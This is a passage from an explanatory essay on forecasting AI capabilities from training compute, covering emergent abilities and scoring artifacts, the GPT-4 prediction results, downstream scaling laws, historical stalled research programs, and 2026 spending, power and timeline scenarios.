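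Tasks with many steps add another complication. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% turns a model that usually fails at a ten-step task into one that usually succeeds. On a 50-step task, the same improvement turns a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds more than half the time. In practice, mistakes are not independent, and a model that can detect and correct its own mistakes succeeds more often than the table shows.

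### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. As compute grows, the score on a task that needs such an ability stays close to random guessing, then rises well above it. The paper lists dozens of examples from earlier work.

| Task | Model | Training compute at which the ability appeared (FLOP) |
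|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam-style questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

(LaMDA and PaLM are Google models.)

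These thresholds depend on the model and the method as well as the task. LaMDA learned to add 8-digit numbers with about 3,500 times less training compute than GPT-3 needed for 4- and 5-digit numbers, because researchers had trained it further to write out intermediate steps. Without that further training, LaMDA needed several times as much compute as GPT-3 on the same arithmetic test. A forecast that applied GPT-3's threshold to LaMDA would have been badly wrong in both cases.

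The opposite mistake is to assume that more compute won't help with a task that current models fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later succeeded with about eight times as much compute and without the changes they had suggested.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

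Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model earns a point only when all five digits are right, its score is roughly the fifth power of its success rate per digit. Steady progress on single digits then looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success.

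"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how models are measured, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four models from the GPT-3 family. When the same outputs were scored by wrong digits instead of wrong answers, scores improved smoothly with model size. The paper also added more test questions, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of 100 sums. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

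Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified on these tests appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when Schaeffer's team switched to the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome.

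Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even while the models' scores stayed near chance. But the loss did not show when the scores would start to rise. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls below a certain threshold, even under continuous scoring rules.

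As Quanta Magazine points out, nobody disputes that large models can complete tasks that small ones cannot. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a jump matters just as much to users. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so users care about the success rate for the whole program. Their result is most useful to forecasters, who may be able to predict a jump by measuring partial success in small models.

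Multiple-choice test results are hard to predict even with this approach. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the probability that models assign to wrong options. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right option and 0.35 to the most likely wrong one. A larger model might raise these to 0.40 and 0.45 and still answer incorrectly, or change them to 0.31 and 0.29 and answer correctly. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as that of the right one.

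### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions made before the model was finished. One was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after training began, by fitting a power law with a lower limit on loss to results from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

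OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It based the prediction on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

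This is the best evidence that a developer can predict an ability from compute, but it covers a favourable case. The method needs a measurable success rate, so OpenAI used only problems that the smaller models could solve at least once in many attempts. The method cannot predict when a model will first solve a problem that none of the smaller models could solve.

On a test called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they became larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did much better than any of them. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

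GPT-3.5 scored in about the bottom 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored in about the top 10%. The jump is this large partly because it is measured in percentiles. The raw score rose by 40%, from 213 to 298 out of 400, but many people score between those two numbers, so a gain of that size moves a model far up the ranking.

Outsiders could not have made these predictions or fully checked them, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute. Its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

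### Newer tests of prediction

Later studies differ on how many abilities follow a predictable curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose before falling, or showed no clear trend.

The curve could also change with the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models improved smoothly as their loss fell, but another group's did not. The two groups used some of the same training text, but details such as the number of answer choices differed. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training collections seemed better.

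Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by controlling the training closely. At Apple, they carried out 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights and predicted scores directly from training compute, without using loss as an intermediate step:

−log(accuracy) = A ÷ C^α

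C is training compute, and A and α vary by test. If accuracy is 50% and α is 0.2, ten times as much compute would raise accuracy to about 65%, and a hundred times as much to about 76%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 tests was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on primary-school maths problems. The forecasts were accurate, but they covered a much smaller increase in compute than the 260-fold step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. They also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when fitting the formula, so their method works only after an ability has begun to appear.

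A more flexible formula than the conventional S-shaped curve may improve forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict how other models' scores will change. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the curve. The network uses scores from earlier in a model's training, so it can't forecast a run that hasn't started.

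Long-range forecasts also depend on whether the link between compute and ability changes over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models with published weights to estimate, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that only the best 2% of models exceeded. This score follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult maths problems.

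They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models above the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of what they expected. On maths, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary with the same pretraining compute. The test periods were only about three months long, so even the four stable tests are weak evidence for the accuracy of a forecast five years ahead.

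### Did stalled research programs look the same?

In hindsight, three signs suggested that limited computing power was holding neural language models back. Larger networks gave larger gains, as Mikolov and colleagues found when they added hidden units. Researchers from Schmidhuber and Heil onwards named slow computers as a main obstacle. Much of the arithmetic could run in parallel, so the models could use graphics processors when these became available.

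These signs come from a program chosen because it succeeded. They are useful for forecasting only if programs that failed showed them less often. Suppose 10 out of 100 stalled programs would succeed with more computing power, and all 10 show the three signs. If 45 of the other 90 also show them, a program with all three has only an 18% chance of success. If only 5 of the 90 do, the chance is 67%. Nobody has counted the real numbers, but some failed programs did show the same signs.

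Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron is the clearest case. Thompson and colleagues quote his 1960 warning that, as connections are added, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive". A perceptron's units can also calculate in parallel. Yet in 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the networks of the time could not learn some very simple rules, such as answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. They mentioned longer chains of units as a possible solution, but researchers abandoned much of the work.

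Thompson and colleagues blame a lack of computing power for this, but training longer chains also required backpropagation, which was not yet in general use. Someone who decided in 1960 that perceptrons needed faster computers would have been right, but would have waited about 50 years for a network of this family to win a major image-recognition contest. In 1980, the program looked like a failure, although it had shown two of the three signs.

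For a while, n-gram models had the remaining sign. They improved steadily with more text, and counting is easy to divide among many computers. But the gains shrank as the models approached the limit that Williams and colleagues estimated. Steady improvement over a limited range had not shown where it would stop.

Complaints about slow computers are probably the weakest of the three signs, since researchers in almost any field could use faster ones. Gains that continue over several tenfold increases in compute, with no sign of levelling off, are much stronger evidence, but they are also the hardest to collect for an unpopular idea. After researchers gave up on the decision-tree language model, nobody funded a test of whether a much larger version would have done better.

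### How earlier forecasts from compute turned out

Decades ago, the roboticist Hans Moravec used trends in computing power to forecast insect-level prototype systems in the 2010s and the first systems somewhat below human level in the 2020s. In 2020, *The Scaling Hypothesis* judged that his dates were holding up. But his descriptions are vague, and it is easy to pick out a successful forecast afterwards.

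A more detailed forecast is easier to check. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) multiplied a range of budgets by a range of prices to estimate the largest training runs of the next 20 to 50 years.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for one run | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁹ | 10²³ |
| Training compute | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP |

The forecast then used Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to convert compute into model size. It compared the result with an upper limit of 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ weights for a model that could match anything a human brain does in one second. It gave models a reasonable chance of matching or exceeding human abilities on all but the tasks that are hardest to train for.

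The forecast's assumption about compute prices has held up so far. It started from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and a historical trend of tenfold growth every five to ten years. MIT FutureTech's cost estimate for 2026 implies about 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, almost ten times as much after six years. At that price, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $10.5 billion, which is within the forecast's range of budgets.

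The assumption about model size did not last as long. According to a note added in mid-2022, the analysis already felt out of date, partly because it did not account for Chinchilla. The forecast was also based on the assumption that methods would not improve significantly. Its compute range spans a factor of a million, or about ten years of growth at the recent rate of 4.1-fold per year.

Thompson and colleagues made a more pessimistic forecast in 2020. They calculated how much compute it would take to reduce the error rate of image recognition on the ImageNet test from 11.5% to 5%. The more optimistic of their two formulas gave 100,000 times as much compute, at a cost of about $100 billion. The other formula fitted the existing results roughly as well but, when extended that far beyond them, gave a figure 100 million times higher.

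"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" (2020) concluded that progress along existing lines was rapidly becoming unaffordable and that researchers would need more efficient methods. For language models, the warning about cost was premature. Four years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3. Like the simple extrapolation from 2016, the warning underestimated how much companies would spend once the results were good enough.

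### Compute, spending and power in 2026

Thompson and colleagues estimated that the computing power used by leading AI systems grew about tenfold per year from 2012 to 2019. The more recent rate of 4.1-fold per year is slower but still requires rapidly growing budgets. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned investment had increased 77% in one year.

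If hardware efficiency keeps growing 32-fold per decade, or about 1.4-fold per year, a 77% annual increase in spending buys about 2.5 times as much computing capacity each year, which is not enough for every use of AI to grow 4.1-fold. Companies could keep increasing the size of their largest runs 4.1-fold per year for a few years by giving them a bigger share of the machines, leaving fewer for customers and smaller experiments.

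Electricity is another limit. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest site in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Suppose a training run used the whole site, the compute per run grew fourfold each year while runs stayed the same length, and chips did 40% more work per watt each year. After three years, the largest run would need about 22 gigawatts. Developers could spread a run over several sites or make it last longer, but they would still need far more power.

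Measured progress in AI has not slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test scores into one scale, on which GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that OpenAI model a score of 167. Scores rose about 10 points per year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 per year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to about April 2024, after which the best score grew about 90% faster.

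### When pretraining is only part of the computation

Pretraining compute alone cannot explain this faster rise. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A forecast based on training compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 as the weaker model.

Developers now do more training after a model has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model tries to solve problems, often in maths or programming, where a program can check the answers. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. The compute this takes depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long they are, so the number of pretraining tokens no longer determines the total.

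Zhang and colleagues found that this extra training matters most for maths and following instructions, where models that had only learned to predict text scored far below the best models with further training. On tests of knowledge, they scored close to the best. The gap in maths probably also helps explain why the best maths scores kept rising at the same level of pretraining compute.

Developers can also use more computation when a model answers. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 100 times as much computation as one that writes 100. Developers can also have the model try a problem several times. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of including a correct solution. The extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which solution is correct.

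Training compute still matters. Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts on HumanEval helped more when the model had used more training compute. A forecast now needs at least the amounts of compute used for pretraining, later training and each answer, and developers often publish none of these.

### Where forecasters disagree about compute

The effect of slower compute growth depends on how closely AI progress follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the two grow at proportional rates. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given success rate, such as 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes.

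future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Suppose compute has been doubling every six months and the horizon every four. If compute growth slows to one doubling a year, the horizon will double only every eight months. A milestone six horizon doublings away will then arrive in four years instead of two.

The paper applies this formula to OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028 and therefore later milestones. Its estimate of the link between compute and capability comes from one company, and that link would change if better methods made up for some of the compute lost to slower growth.

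Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Sustaining that rate for several years requires continued growth in compute or faster improvement in methods. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute, expected appreciable slowing from 2027. Such forecasts differ largely because of different assumptions about whether spending can keep growing and, if it can't, whether methods can make up for it.

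The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100 and are based on a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

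If hardware efficiency kept growing 32-fold per decade, it alone would provide about 4,000 times as much compute for the same money by 2050. A forecaster who gives a late date may therefore believe either that the necessary compute is still out of reach or that compute is not the main obstacle, so the dates alone cannot settle this part of the disagreement. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

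### Three scenarios

Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson, writing for MIT FutureTech, describe three ways the next decade could go. All three start from the fact that spending on training cannot keep growing at its recent rate unless AI greatly increases economic growth. They calculate that if the trend simply continued, spending on a leading model would exceed world economic output by 2040. If a training run cost $1 billion in 2026, spending would have to grow about 2.3-fold per year to reach that level by then.

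In the first scenario, AI powerful enough to transform the economy needs only a few more tenfold increases in compute. Investors can pay for these before they see a return, and the resulting economic growth funds later increases.

In the second case, this kind of AI is further away, but each new model brings in enough revenue to fund a larger one. Spending grows at the pace of revenue, more slowly than it does today, but still contributes more to progress than improvements in hardware efficiency do.

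In the third case, the next major advance requires many more tenfold increases in compute, and revenue from larger models does not cover their cost. Developers then have to wait for cheaper hardware, as they did in the 1990s. If compute grows 1.4-fold per year, a hundredfold increase takes about 13 years, compared with a little over three years at 4.1-fold.

Revenue is the best early evidence for distinguishing the last two scenarios. If revenue keeps pace with investment, developers can continue to build larger systems even without a breakthrough. If it falls behind, growth in compute should slow towards the rate at which hardware efficiency improves. Strong revenue alone would not confirm the first scenario, which also requires AI to speed up economic growth.

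The size of the largest pretraining run has become a less reliable sign of how fast a company's use of computation is growing. A developer may stop enlarging its pretraining runs because it has run out of money, or because reinforcement learning and longer answers give a better return. Only a count of all the computation the company uses, for training and for answering, would show whether growth had slowed.
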